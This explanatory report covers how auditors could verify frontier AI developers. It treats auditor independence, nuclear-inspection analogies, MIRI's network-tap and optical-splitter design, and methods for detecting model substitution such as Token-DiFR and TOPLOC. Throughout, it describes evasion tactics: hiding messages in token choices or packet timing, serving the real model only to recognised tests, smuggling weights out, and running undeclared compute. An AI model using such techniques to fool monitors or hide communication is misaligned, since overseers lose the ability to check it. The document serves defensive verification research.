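Brundage and colleagues set out what an auditor would need if it couldn't assume the developer was honest. At the second of their four levels, the auditor repeats a sample of the developer's tests to see whether the developer ran them as described. The third level is a multi-year engagement in which the auditor can examine every model's internals and investigate any concern. At the highest level, the auditor checks continuously for active deception and understands all the developer's systems, its computing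 hardware and how it makes decisions.

The hardware matters because a company can hide a model more easily than it can hide the chips that run it. Suppose a developer has 100,000 AI chips and its records show what 90,000 of them are doing. The other 10,000 could be idle, badly documented, or running a model that the auditor has never heard of. An auditor that tests only the models it is shown would never ask about those chips. Brundage and colleagues list several ways an audit could miss a model even if the company is honest. For example, a company may have one version of a model for the public and another, with fewer restrictions, for its staff.

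They also want the auditor to find out who wrote each document and what that person stood to gain. Interviews with staff in different departments can show whether people follow the written rules, and a lie is harder to maintain when many people have to tell it.

Several of their proposals address auditors that are too friendly with the company they audit. Auditors would disclose their financial ties to the company and work under standard terms, so that a company couldn't shop around for a lenient auditor. People who moved between a company and an auditor would have to wait before working on the other side. A supervisory body, modelled on the one that oversees accounting firms in the United States, could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The auditor would also choose its own tests and pass marks, instead of just confirming the company's.

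Embedding evaluators with employee-like access goes well beyond the lowest level, which consists of a few weeks of black-box testing. But if the company can end the arrangement, it falls short of what Brundage and colleagues require to guard against deception. The top two levels also depend on tools that didn't exist in January 2026, including reliable ways to account for all of a company's computing.

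### What the rules require

New rules will bring in more outside auditors, but an independent auditor can still rely on tests that the developer ran. An Illinois law, SB 315, will require annual independent audits of large AI developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Anthropic says that companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. That deadline leaves little time to negotiate who will control the machines, so the first audits may well rely on whatever access the companies already offer.

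Article 92 of the European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose AI model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can request access through an *API* (a connection for sending the model questions over a network) or by other technical means, including access to source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine, so it can't withdraw access as freely as Anthropic could withdraw METR's. But the Act doesn't require the tests to run on a machine outside the developer's control, and if the Commission asks only for API access, the developer still runs the model.

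## What can be done when neither side trusts the other's machines?

The European Commission can fine a developer that refuses access, but a government that wants to check a rival's AI data centres has no such power and more reason to expect cheating. In the hardest case, the developer and the auditor are both states, each working with all its companies. Either could tamper with chips, and there is no vendor or third country that both trust, so neither could rely on an attestation from the other's hardware.

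### Nuclear inspections

Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem for more than thirty years. A treaty might require them to confirm that an object is a genuine warhead before its owner, the host, dismantles it. Engineers have developed instruments for this called *information barriers*, which measure the object's radiation and show only "pass" or "fail", like the program in the Underhanded C Contest. The inspectors fear that an instrument supplied by the host has a hidden switch that turns every result into a pass, while the host fears that one supplied by the inspectors secretly records details of the weapon's design.

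MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012) write in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* that satisfying one side is fairly easy. Satisfying both is harder because each wants to be the last to examine the instrument in private. MacArthur and colleagues propose that the two sides design it together and that the host then checks several identical copies. The inspectors would pick one copy at random to use and another to take home and dismantle.

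Suppose the host has secretly altered two of five copies, and the inspectors randomly choose one to use and another to take home and dismantle. The host succeeds only if the inspectors use an altered copy and take home a sound one, which happens with probability 2/5 × 3/4, or 30%. The inspectors have a 40% chance of taking home an altered copy and discovering the fraud. Altering more copies or fewer doesn't improve the host's odds. If there are ten copies and the inspectors take home four, the host's best chance falls to about 11%. The method works only if dismantling a copy reveals the alteration and both sides can guard the copies between selection and use. MacArthur and colleagues warn that this can be cumbersome and expensive, and that the practical details are "not well understood".

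Britain and Norway began jointly developing a simple, fairly cheap information barrier in 2007, according to the UK government (2010). Their first device looked for cobalt-60, which stood in for the material in a weapon. The UK government (2012) later said that in a 2010 exercise, the host supplied and operated the equipment to protect its own security but agreed to random selection and a confirmatory inspection.

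Another approach is to make the electronics so simple that there is nowhere to hide a switch. Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, describe an information barrier they built from an Apple IIe, a home computer of the early 1980s. Its processor has about 4,200 transistors, compared with billions in a modern one, and enthusiasts have mapped its entire circuit. Nobody designing it in the 1970s had any reason to plant a flaw that would defeat a warhead inspection. The computer sorts gamma rays into 12 energy bands and compares the count in each band, $M_i$, with a reference count, $T_i$, from a genuine warhead:

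$$\chi^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{12} \frac{(M_i - T_i)^2}{T_i}$$

If the total is too large, the object fails. A measurement takes two to three minutes. *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020) adds a punched card that holds the secret reference counts. The machine displays the card's hash at every inspection, so the host can't switch cards unnoticed.

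Kütt and Glaser concluded that, after thirty years of research, nobody had demonstrated an instrument that a host would allow near a real warhead and that inspectors could also trust. The United States once approved an information barrier for use on a classified object in front of Russian visitors, but Glaser and colleagues note that the visitors could not check the instrument.

Auditing AI is harder still, because the auditor may have to run a whole model on modern chips, while the Apple IIe has to compare only 12 numbers. Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that no known method can image a leading chip's tens of billions of transistors without destroying it. It is also impossible to prove that two chips are identical, so dismantling one reveals little about those still in use. Random selection can still help if the developer would need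 to alter many chips, but not if altering one is enough.

*Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* suggests dividing a nuclear inspection instrument between the two sides. The host provides the hardware that handles the secret measurement, the inspectors provide the program that runs on it, and each side provides its own equipment for communicating the result. A recent plan for AI data centres takes this division further.

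### Recording first and checking later

In MIRI's plan, which Naci Cankaya drafted, each side uses its own computers, and simple optical parts control what those computers can send and receive. The plan doesn't rely on building a processor that both sides trust.

1. A small device called a *network tap* sits on each cable between a group of AI servers and the outside world. It hashes the traffic without interpreting it and sends only the hashes to the auditor.
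2. The developer stores the traffic, or keeps what it needs to reproduce it exactly. It also lists what each stretch of hashes covers, such as the answer to a particular request.
3. Later, the auditor picks some of the hashes at random. The developer has to feed the matching traffic into an isolated room in its own data centre, which contains a computer from each side and preferably one from a third party.
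4. Each computer checks the traffic against the hashes. It then reruns the model on the recorded question, compares the result with the recorded answer, and checks whether the work followed the agreed rules.
5. The computers compare their verdicts. A verdict leaves the room only if they agree.

The auditor's computer can read the developer's weights and its customers' messages, so the developer has to control everything that leaves that computer. An *optical splitter*, in its simplest form two glass fibres fused together, gives the developer an exact copy of everything the auditor's device sends. The developer can recompute a tap's hashes from its own copy of the traffic and confirm that the tap sent nothing else. The developer could also inspect every message leaving the amanat server.

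The auditor's device could still hide information in the timing or wavelength of its light pulses, so the developer's equipment receives the signal and sends a fresh copy with its own timing. The auditor has no reason to trust that equipment, so a second splitter returns the fresh copy to the auditor's device, which checks that it matches the original. Splitters have no electronics that could hide a program, and either side can examine them under a microscope.

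### What happens to a substituted program

Suppose the auditor asks a model how to make a nerve agent. The model would answer, but the developer has put a program in front of it that returns a refusal. Under MIRI's plan, the tap records the refusal's hash, and the developer must later show where the refusal came from.

| What the developer does | What happens |
|---|---|
| It supplies the model's real answer instead of the refusal | The hash doesn't match, and the developer fails the check |
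| It supplies the refusal, and its computer reruns the model honestly | Both computers report that the model gives a different answer |
| It supplies the refusal, and its computer falsely confirms it | The two computers disagree, no verdict leaves, and an investigation begins |
| It names another model that really would refuse | The auditor learns that it tested the wrong model |

The developer can't produce a false pass because it controls only one of the computers. It can always block a verdict by causing a disagreement, so the auditor shouldn't treat a missing verdict as a pass. The auditor's computer could also fake a disagreement to signal "yes" about some secret. Each fake would leak one bit, so MIRI wants the two sides to agree in advance on how many failures they will tolerate.

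A computer simple enough for the auditor to trust fully would probably be too slow to rerun a large model. MIRI proposes letting it pass the work to ordinary AI chips that the auditor doesn't trust. The computer gives the chips the question but withholds the recorded answer so that they can't repeat it. Because some answers are predictable, the chips could sometimes pass without doing the computation correctly, although MIRI concludes that they can't. For example, if the developer had tampered with the chips too, they could follow the same hidden rule as the substituted program and refuse every question about nerve agents. Using chips from several manufacturers would make this harder.

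### How many records to check

The calculation for challenged ballots applies here too. If 1% of the records are false and checking a false record always exposes it, 300 random checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. The total number of records hardly matters. MIRI estimates that a fleet of 200,000 AI chips might handle 17 billion requests a day, and 300 checks would be as informative there as in a fleet a thousandth of the size. If only 0.1% of the records were false, the auditor would need about 3,000 checks for the same chance of finding one.

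Rarer cheating is much harder to find. If one record in a million is false, the developer is still hiding 17,000 requests a day. An auditor that makes 3,000 checks a day has a 0.3% chance of finding a false record on a given day and about a 67% chance over a year. Whether that detection rate is good enough depends on what someone could do with 17,000 secret requests a day.

The developer could also respond to these checks with zero-knowledge proofs, so that the auditor's computer would never handle the developer's secrets. MIRI treats this as plan B, mainly because of the computation required. From the speed of zkLLM, the 2024 proof system, it calculates that 100 chips could prove about 11,000 requests a day for a model with 13 billion parameters. FlashProve is far faster, which makes plan B more attractive. However, the rounding these proofs require may still make their results differ slightly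 from what the AI chips originally produced.

### Deterring a secret cheat

Random checks are most useful against a state that wants to break an agreement without anyone knowing. MIRI borrows a model of such *covert adversaries* from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell. If $q$ is the probability of getting caught, $C$ is the cost of getting caught and $G$ is the gain from cheating, the state has no reason to cheat when

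$$qC > G$$

If a cheater would lose ten times as much by being caught as it would gain by cheating, any chance of detection above 10% is enough to deter it. A covert attacker, unlike an openly hostile one, can't keep trying until something works, because a single failure would expose it. The auditor can also keep the hashes and recheck old records with better software, so the cheater has to guess what that software will be able to find.

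Deterrence has limits, though. A state can build a replica of the system and practise its attack until it works reliably. And if its leaders thought a secret model would give them a decisive military advantage, $G$ might exceed any penalty the other side could impose.

Innocent errors also weaken deterrence, because a cheating developer can blame a malfunction, such as a cosmic ray flipping a bit in memory or the checking software misjudging an unusual case. Suppose the auditor checks 3,000 records a day and one in 1,000 fails for an innocent reason, an average of three failures a day. If the developer falsifies another one in 1,000, the average rises to six, but an honest developer would also have six or more failures on about one day in twelve. After a month, the auditor would have found about 180 failures instead of 90. That is too many to explain by chance, but the developer could still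 blame a bad batch of chips. The developer might also run unreliable equipment from the start so that the auditor comes to expect a high failure rate.

Nuclear inspectors must accept some false alarms too. At Glaser and colleagues' example threshold, a genuine warhead fails about once in 1,000 tests, and the inspectors can measure it again. An AI auditor can likewise rerun a record, which helps if the error happened during the check. But if the error happened in the original run, the recorded answer is wrong and no honest rerun will reproduce it.

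MIRI wants the two sides to learn which false alarms are common before they rely on the system. It also wants them to agree on a series of further disclosures that always ends by establishing whether a mismatch was an accident or cheating. MIRI doesn't say what those disclosures should be and regards the question as partly political. That omission is probably the biggest gap in the plan, because the agreement will soon collapse if the auditor treats every fault as a violation, and the checks won't deter cheating if the auditor accepts every excuse.

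### Getting the same answer twice

These checks work well only if an honest rerun gives exactly the same answer, which AI chips don't guarantee. A computer rounds its results as it goes, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 + 4 comes to 1,000 if the computer works from left to right, because it rounds 1,004 down each time. If it adds the fours first, it gets 1,008 and rounds that to 1,010. AI chips divide long sums into parts, and how they divide them can depend on how many requests they are handling at once.

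MIRI therefore wants the developer to record that number, along with the type of chip, the software and how the chips shared the work. Cankaya has shown with Qwen3 4B, a small language model, that a simulation can use such details to reproduce the original arithmetic. The simulator is a proof of concept and is not yet efficient.

If the auditor tolerates small differences instead, the developer can use them to smuggle out information. A language model often has several plausible next words, and the developer could choose among them to encode a hidden message. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that even careful checks could leave room for about 0.1 bits per token. With 200,000 chips each producing 2,000 tokens a second, this comes to 40 million bits a second. At that rate, a developer that had secretly trained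 a one-terabyte model could smuggle it out in less than three days.

Network traffic can also carry hidden messages, for example in packet fields whose values are arbitrary. Cankaya and colleagues add a device that overwrites these fields with random numbers. To prevent either side from choosing the numbers, each side commits to one of its own before both are revealed. The device then combines the two, writing a 1 wherever their bits differ and a 0 wherever they match. If the developer picks 0110 and the auditor picks 0011, the result is 0101. As long as one side picks at random, the other can't control the result. The device also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that their timing can't carry a message.

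*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes measuring how well a permitted computation predicts a randomly chosen output, instead of requiring an exact rerun. A better prediction leaves less room for a hidden message.

### Shared or separate hardware

A 2025 report by Harack and colleagues for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative relies more on hardware and code that both sides have verified. Engineers from rival states would develop the checking equipment together, or publish the designs and pay anyone who found a flaw. Inspectors would confirm that each data centre matched its plans, and cameras and other sensors would then monitor it for tampering. Once both sides trusted the hardware, they could use attestation to confirm which code it was running. The developer would send encrypted records to a data centre in neutral territory, where software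 agreed by both sides would check them.

MIRI's separate computers look more realistic for rival states than a jointly trusted chip. Making a chip together would expose the trade secrets of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, and neither side could check an advanced chip afterwards. MIRI's plan also keeps all confidential data at the developer's site. But it puts the auditor's computer in a rival's building and may require an isolated room in every monitored data centre. A few neutral sites would be easier to guard, if the two sides could agree on where to put them.

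The two approaches also overlap. Harack and colleagues ask whether two or three untrusted recorders could replace a single trusted one, an idea that Cankaya and colleagues have developed in detail. Both depend on inspectors who can check the buildings and cables.

### What exists so far

Stock exchanges already use network taps to record trading, and optical splitters are ordinary products, but the complete system is still only a design. Cankaya and colleagues have simulated their recording device in software at about 39 million bits a second, while a typical data-centre link carries 100 billion. They expect a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months, after which security specialists should try to break it.

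Baker and colleagues expect that developers will be able to get round such devices until research makes substantial progress. They propose several independent layers of verification, including whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and intelligence work. These need much less preparation than new hardware, but how well they work depends on how many people know about the cheating and how loyal those people are.

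Even a perfect tap misses data that the developer sends around it, for example by radio or through the power lines. MIRI therefore wants guards and sensors to monitor who enters the data centre, what equipment they touch and whether the servers give off suspicious signals. It considers keeping hidden transmissions below a few thousand bits a second much more achievable than stopping them entirely. At 1,000 bits a second, a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years to leak.

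The isolated room needs much stricter protection, because the auditor's own computer handles the developer's secrets there and even a few leaked bits could matter. MIRI thinks the room might need only three racks of servers, which would make it easier to guard than a whole data centre. But a reader of the plan's online version, *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, pointed out that a state could still use a data centre the auditor doesn't know about.

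## How can an auditor know that the system tested is the system in use?

A developer can get a faulty product through an audit without giving the auditor a false answer. In the eight-table example, the product output False at 46 because table 1 subtracted 20 instead of 15. Suppose the developer corrects that number in the design it encrypts and submits, but keeps selling the version that subtracts 20. In the submitted design, table 1 gives 31, table 5 gives True, and the agreed encoder decrypts the result correctly. VS.Checker confirms every answer, and anyone who replays the audit reaches the same verdict.

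The auditor has correctly approved a design that nobody uses. The audit lacks *binding*, which is evidence that what was tested is what was shipped. No step in Cai and colleagues' scheme connects the encrypted design to the finished component.

A carmaker that has bought the component could easily add such a step. The public record contains the test inputs and answers, so the carmaker can feed 46 to the real component and check whether it outputs True. If the record has no input in the failing range, this comparison will miss a swap, but the developer would not have needed a swap to pass the test. A more careful developer could defeat this comparison by making the real component recognise the published inputs and answer only those correctly.

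The other defences differ in what they offer as a link.

| Defence | What links the test to the product |
|---|---|
| Questioning the developer | Nothing |
| Zero-knowledge proof of a score | The commitment to the weights, if users' answers also come with proofs against it |
| Attestation | The hash of the model, if users check that the machine answering them reports the same one |
| Published source code | A reproducible build, if the buyer can hash the program it receives |
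| Amanat server | Its signature on the executable that it compiled from the code it checked |
| Network taps | The traffic itself, which comes from the system in use |

A proof or an attestation that nobody checks after the audit leaves the gap as wide as VS.Checker does.

### Cars, leaderboards and resold models

Volkswagen's cars ran software that changed its behaviour during emissions tests. Comparing hashes would not have exposed this, because Volkswagen sold the same cars that it submitted for testing. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency said in a notice of violation that the cars emitted 10 to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides on the road. The agency estimated that about 482,000 cars in the United States were affected.

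Moritz Contag and colleagues analysed the engine software in 2017. One check in the software compared the distance the car had covered with the time since the engine started. If the car stayed within limits that matched an official test, the software kept the emissions controls working properly. The team examined about 900 versions of the software and found a possible cheat in more than 400 of them, spanning eight years. An auditor with the source code might have noticed these checks. Instead, researchers at West Virginia University exposed the problem by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment.

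When Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised a score of 1417 on Chatbot Arena, enough for second place. The score came from an experimental version, tuned for conversation, that Meta did not release. The released model later came 32nd. Meta's announcement mentioned the experimental version, but the site's operators said Meta should have made the customisation clearer. The operators could have avoided the confusion by running the published weights themselves.

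Singh and colleagues also counted 27 private variants from Meta on the same site. Checking any one model would not have revealed that the reporting was selective, but a rule requiring developers to register every variant before testing it would have.

Substitution can also happen after a model goes on sale. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, often in countries where the official service isn't available. They found 17 such services used in 187 research papers and tested three in depth. Of 24 models on offer, 11 failed an identity check and another three differed substantially from the official version. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% of a set of medical questions correctly through the official service and about 37% through the resellers.

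Zhang and colleagues treat a match with a different model as evidence of substitution rather than proof, because their identity check only compares a model's answers with the typical answers of known models. Poor performance might also come from a badly run service. The resellers are a poor guide to how a leading developer would behave, because individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17. But the study shows how an audit can go wrong when the auditor connects to a model by name. The resellers' models scored anywhere from somewhat less harmful than the official ones to nearly twice as harmful, so a safety researcher using them could have judged an official model to be safer or more harmful than it is, without ever testing it.

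### Building, hashing and attesting

The most direct remedy is to make the tested copy and the shipped copy from the same files. The amanat server does this for ordinary software by checking and compiling the same source code. An AI company would have to load its test machines and its customers' machines from the same signed package, which would need to contain much more than the weights. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) lists changes that a company might make to save money or steer the answers, including storing numbers less precisely, removing some weights and adding hidden instructions. If the system in use includes such changes, an auditor who tested the model without them has tested a different system.

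Publishing a hash of the weights works well if the weights are public, because anyone who downloads the model can recompute the hash. If the weights are secret, outsiders must trust the developer that the hash belongs to the model answering their queries. A hash also doesn't show whether a change is trivial or dangerous, so after any rounding or retraining the auditor has to repeat the audit or find other evidence that the old result still applies. This would be burdensome for companies that update their models every few weeks.

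Attesting each answer, as Attestable Audits does, links the hash to the machine that a particular user is talking to. This would have caught the resellers if users' software rejected answers without a valid attestation. It would not have caught cheating like Volkswagen's, because a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test still has the same hash.

A company can also detect tests and treat them differently, as Volkswagen did, using software outside the model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025; a different Cai from the one behind the encoder) describes a provider that compares incoming questions with known tests, then sends anything that looks like a test to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one. An auditor can counter this by using an ordinary customer account to send new questions that resemble ordinary requests.

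### Comparing answers without inside help

An auditor who can't get attestations can still compare answers from the system in use with those of a trusted copy. Asking the model to identify itself helps little. Cai, Shi and colleagues found that models could usually name their family but not their size, and that a hidden instruction could make them misidentify themselves. Programs trained to recognise a model's writing style did no better than chance at distinguishing a full-precision model from a quantized one.

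*API-TAIL* (2026), a method from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, is designed to detect a provider that substitutes a cheaper model for only some requests. The auditor runs the claimed model on its own machine and measures how improbable each answer is under that model. Honest providers use different settings, such as the *temperature*, which controls how random the answers are, and these settings tend to make the whole batch of answers more or less probable. The method therefore fits one temperature to the batch, then counts the answers that are still very improbable. It raises an alarm if there are more of them than honest settings would produce.

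Across 26 honest services, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. When 10% of 200 answers came from a substitute model and the rest were genuine, the method caught the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of model and test. It did badly against an older version of the same model. With typical user settings, it caught that version 69% of the time when one company ran it and never when the developer's own platform did, even with 400 answers. The requests cost under 16 cents, so an auditor could repeat the check often, but a pass is weak evidence that the service isn't running a close relative of the claimed model.

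These tests can also flag honest changes. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports a test that flagged 78% of substitutions and only 8% of small temperature changes, but also 61% of cases in which the same model had switched between low and high reasoning effort. A customer checking for fraud would call those false alarms, but a safety auditor might want to know about them, because a model that fails a dangerous task at low effort may succeed at high effort.

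### Sharing the dice

A language model picks each token partly at random, which makes a dishonest provider harder to detect. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) removes most of this difficulty by fixing the randomness in advance. The model gives every possible next token a score, and the software adds random noise to each score and picks the highest total. The noise comes from a *seed*, a number that produces the same sequence every time. An auditor with the weights and the seed can therefore work out which token an honest provider would have picked.

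Suppose the model scores "yes" at 2.0 and "no" at 1.5, and the seed adds 0.1 to "yes" and 0.9 to "no". The totals are 2.1 and 2.4, so the answer should be "no". If the provider returns "yes", the gap is 0.3. In general, for scores $\ell_i$, noise $g_i$, temperature $T$ and a returned token $c$, the gap is

$$\delta = \max_i(\ell_i + Tg_i) - (\ell_c + Tg_c)$$

The auditor can feed the finished text to its own copy of the model in a single pass, without writing the answer again. It then averages the gaps over many tokens.

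The Token-DiFR method needed about 300 tokens to detect a model quantized to 4 bits per weight. Given one batch of that size from an honest provider and one from the quantized model, it assigned the quantized model's batch the more suspicious score over 99.9% of the time. Simpler checks that only measure how surprising the text is are easier to fool. When Karvonen and colleagues adjusted the temperature of a quantized model until its average surprise matched the original's, such a check did little better than chance, but Token-DiFR still detected the quantized model.

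*TOPLOC* needs no shared seed but does need the provider's help. As the model generates text, the provider records the 128 largest values in its last layer every 32 tokens and compresses them into 258 bytes. The auditor runs its own copy of the model on the same text and compares the values. Across different chips and software, at most 28 of an honest provider's 128 values differed in rough size from the auditor's. At least 67 differed when the provider added a hidden instruction to praise tacos, and at least 125 differed when it used another model. Ong and colleagues set the limit at 38 and found no false alarms or misses in their own tests.

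*INTELLECT-2* (2025) used the method while training a model with the help of computers contributed by strangers. The organisers checked batches of work at random, paid for valid ones and penalised invalid ones. Checking the answers could be up to 100 times faster than producing them.

Yet *TOPLOC* would miss a malicious encoder. If a substitute program refuses the nerve-agent question, the developer can run the real model over the refusal and record the values. The auditor does the same and gets a match, because the values show only how the real model processes the text. Karvonen and colleagues raise this objection to all such methods, including one of their own that compares internal values.

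Token-DiFR does better because it checks whether the model would have produced those words. But a short refusal provides little evidence. Once the text begins "Sorry, I", the real model may well continue with "can't", so perhaps only the first word or two will look wrong. Even in most of the honest set-ups that Karvonen and colleagues tried, the auditor's copy ruled out between about 4 and 12 of every 10,000 tokens altogether, so an auditor would have to check many refusals together before accusing anyone.

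### Honest machines that disagree

Those stray tokens come from the same rounding differences that complicate MIRI's reruns. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards may then be different. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which the same question, put 1,000 times to the same large model with no randomness in its choices, produced 80 different answers. Token-DiFR avoids the problem by judging each token given the words the provider returned before it, so one early difference doesn't affect how it judges the rest. *TOPLOC* relies on the largest values because rounding affects them least.

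The auditor still has to decide how much disagreement to accept. If the provider and the auditor use the same kind of chip and the same software, Token-DiFR can detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 within a few thousand tokens. When the auditor had to allow for several kinds of chip, Token-DiFR failed to detect this change after 10,000 tokens with Qwen3-30B, one of the three models tested. For the same model, switching to another popular program, which an honest provider might do, changed the results about as much as a cost-saving compression that Karvonen and colleagues wanted to catch. They excluded that program from their definition of honest behaviour, which is reasonable, but the mathematics doesn't require it.

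Karvonen and colleagues tested five companies that sell access to Llama 3.1 8B, a small public model, and two matched what they advertised. The other three differed more, but at least two were using an older format for conversations, which probably explained much of the difference, so the researchers don't accuse anyone of using a worse model. They ran these tests at temperature zero, where the model always picks the highest-scoring token and the auditor needs no seed. A dishonest company could notice this unusual setting and serve the real model only for those requests.

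Ong and colleagues acknowledge that *TOPLOC* may not reliably detect slight retraining or minor changes to the instructions. This matters for safety audits because a developer might need only slight retraining to remove a model's refusals, and could then sell a more dangerous model than the one it submitted.

### Who runs the reference copy?

Token-DiFR and *TOPLOC* require the weights, so an outside auditor can use them on public models but not on models whose weights are secret. The auditor could save the answers from the audit and compare them with those that customers get later, but this is much weaker evidence. In the *API-TAIL* tests, a method that needs only samples from both systems never detected a 10% substitution with 200 requests. For stronger evidence, the developer has to keep a reference copy somewhere that the auditor trusts.

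*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system meant to stop a thief who has taken over a company's AI servers from smuggling out the model's weights inside ordinary answers. A gateway records every question, answer and seed, and a separate verification server reruns a random sample. In the paper's example, this increases the time needed to steal a one-terabyte model from about one day to more than 200.

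Rinberg and colleagues' guarantee holds only if the verification server runs its code as written, the records are complete and accurate, and the thief can't predict which answers the server will check. If the thief controlled the records, it could send one answer to the outside world and record another that the model would have given. The server would then confirm the recorded answer, not the one that was sent. The researchers suggest keeping the server's code simple and having several independent teams run their own servers.

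A company guarding its own weights can reasonably make these assumptions, because it chooses the server and wants it to run the correct program. In an audit, the company is the suspect, and if it runs the verification server, it can replace the checking program just as it could have replaced the encoder. The auditor therefore needs control over the server or independent evidence of what it ran, and the developer then needs protection against the auditor. MIRI's arrangement of separate computers and network taps is one attempt to meet both needs.

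### Copies that nobody declares

Even if every declared system has the right hash, gives the same answers as the reference copy and runs on sound hardware, the developer can still start a second virtual machine on the same computer, with a different model and no monitoring. The first machine's attestation doesn't cover the second. Gloria Z calls this the "gaping hole" in using attestation to check a whole data centre.

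Even a small hidden share can matter. Gloria Z imagines a data centre with 10,000 chips, each performing $10^{15}$ operations per second, whose owner hides 1% of its capacity. MIRI's proposed treaty would set its strict limit on training at $10^{24}$ operations. The hidden share would reach that limit in

$$\frac{10^{24}}{0.01 \times 10^{4} \times 10^{15}} = 10^7 \text{ seconds} \approx 116 \text{ days}$$

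Training rarely uses a chip's full speed, and at 40% of full speed the same work would take about 290 days. But 1% of a fleet of 200,000 chips, running at full speed, would reach the limit in about six days. Running a finished model takes far less computing than training one, so a developer might need only a few chips to use a forbidden model in secret.

Baker and colleagues treat this as a separate task from checking declared work, and divide it into accounting for all the computing in known data centres and ruling out hidden ones. They limit their proposals to projects that use thousands of chips for several months. The hidden share in Gloria Z's example equals only 100 chips, so a system designed for projects of that size might never detect it.

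Within a known data centre, an auditor could compare the declared work with the electricity used and the traffic on the network, since training and answering questions produce different patterns in both. But to notice a 1% discrepancy, the auditor would have to predict the total to within less than 1%, and Baker and colleagues list predicting a workload's power use as an open problem. The developer could also exaggerate how much computing its declared work needs and use the difference for undeclared work. To detect this, the auditor would have to rerun some of the declared work.

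Gloria Z also suggests surprise tests of a chip's memory. The auditor asks for a quick calculation that uses the declared model's weights. A chip that has loaded something else has to fetch the weights first, so its answer arrives late. Counters built into the processor could show in more detail what it is doing, but researchers have shown that such counters can reveal secrets from inside protected virtual machines, so developers would have good reason to object. A developer would find it harder to fake several of these measurements at once than just one, though none would help with a data centre the auditor doesn't know about.
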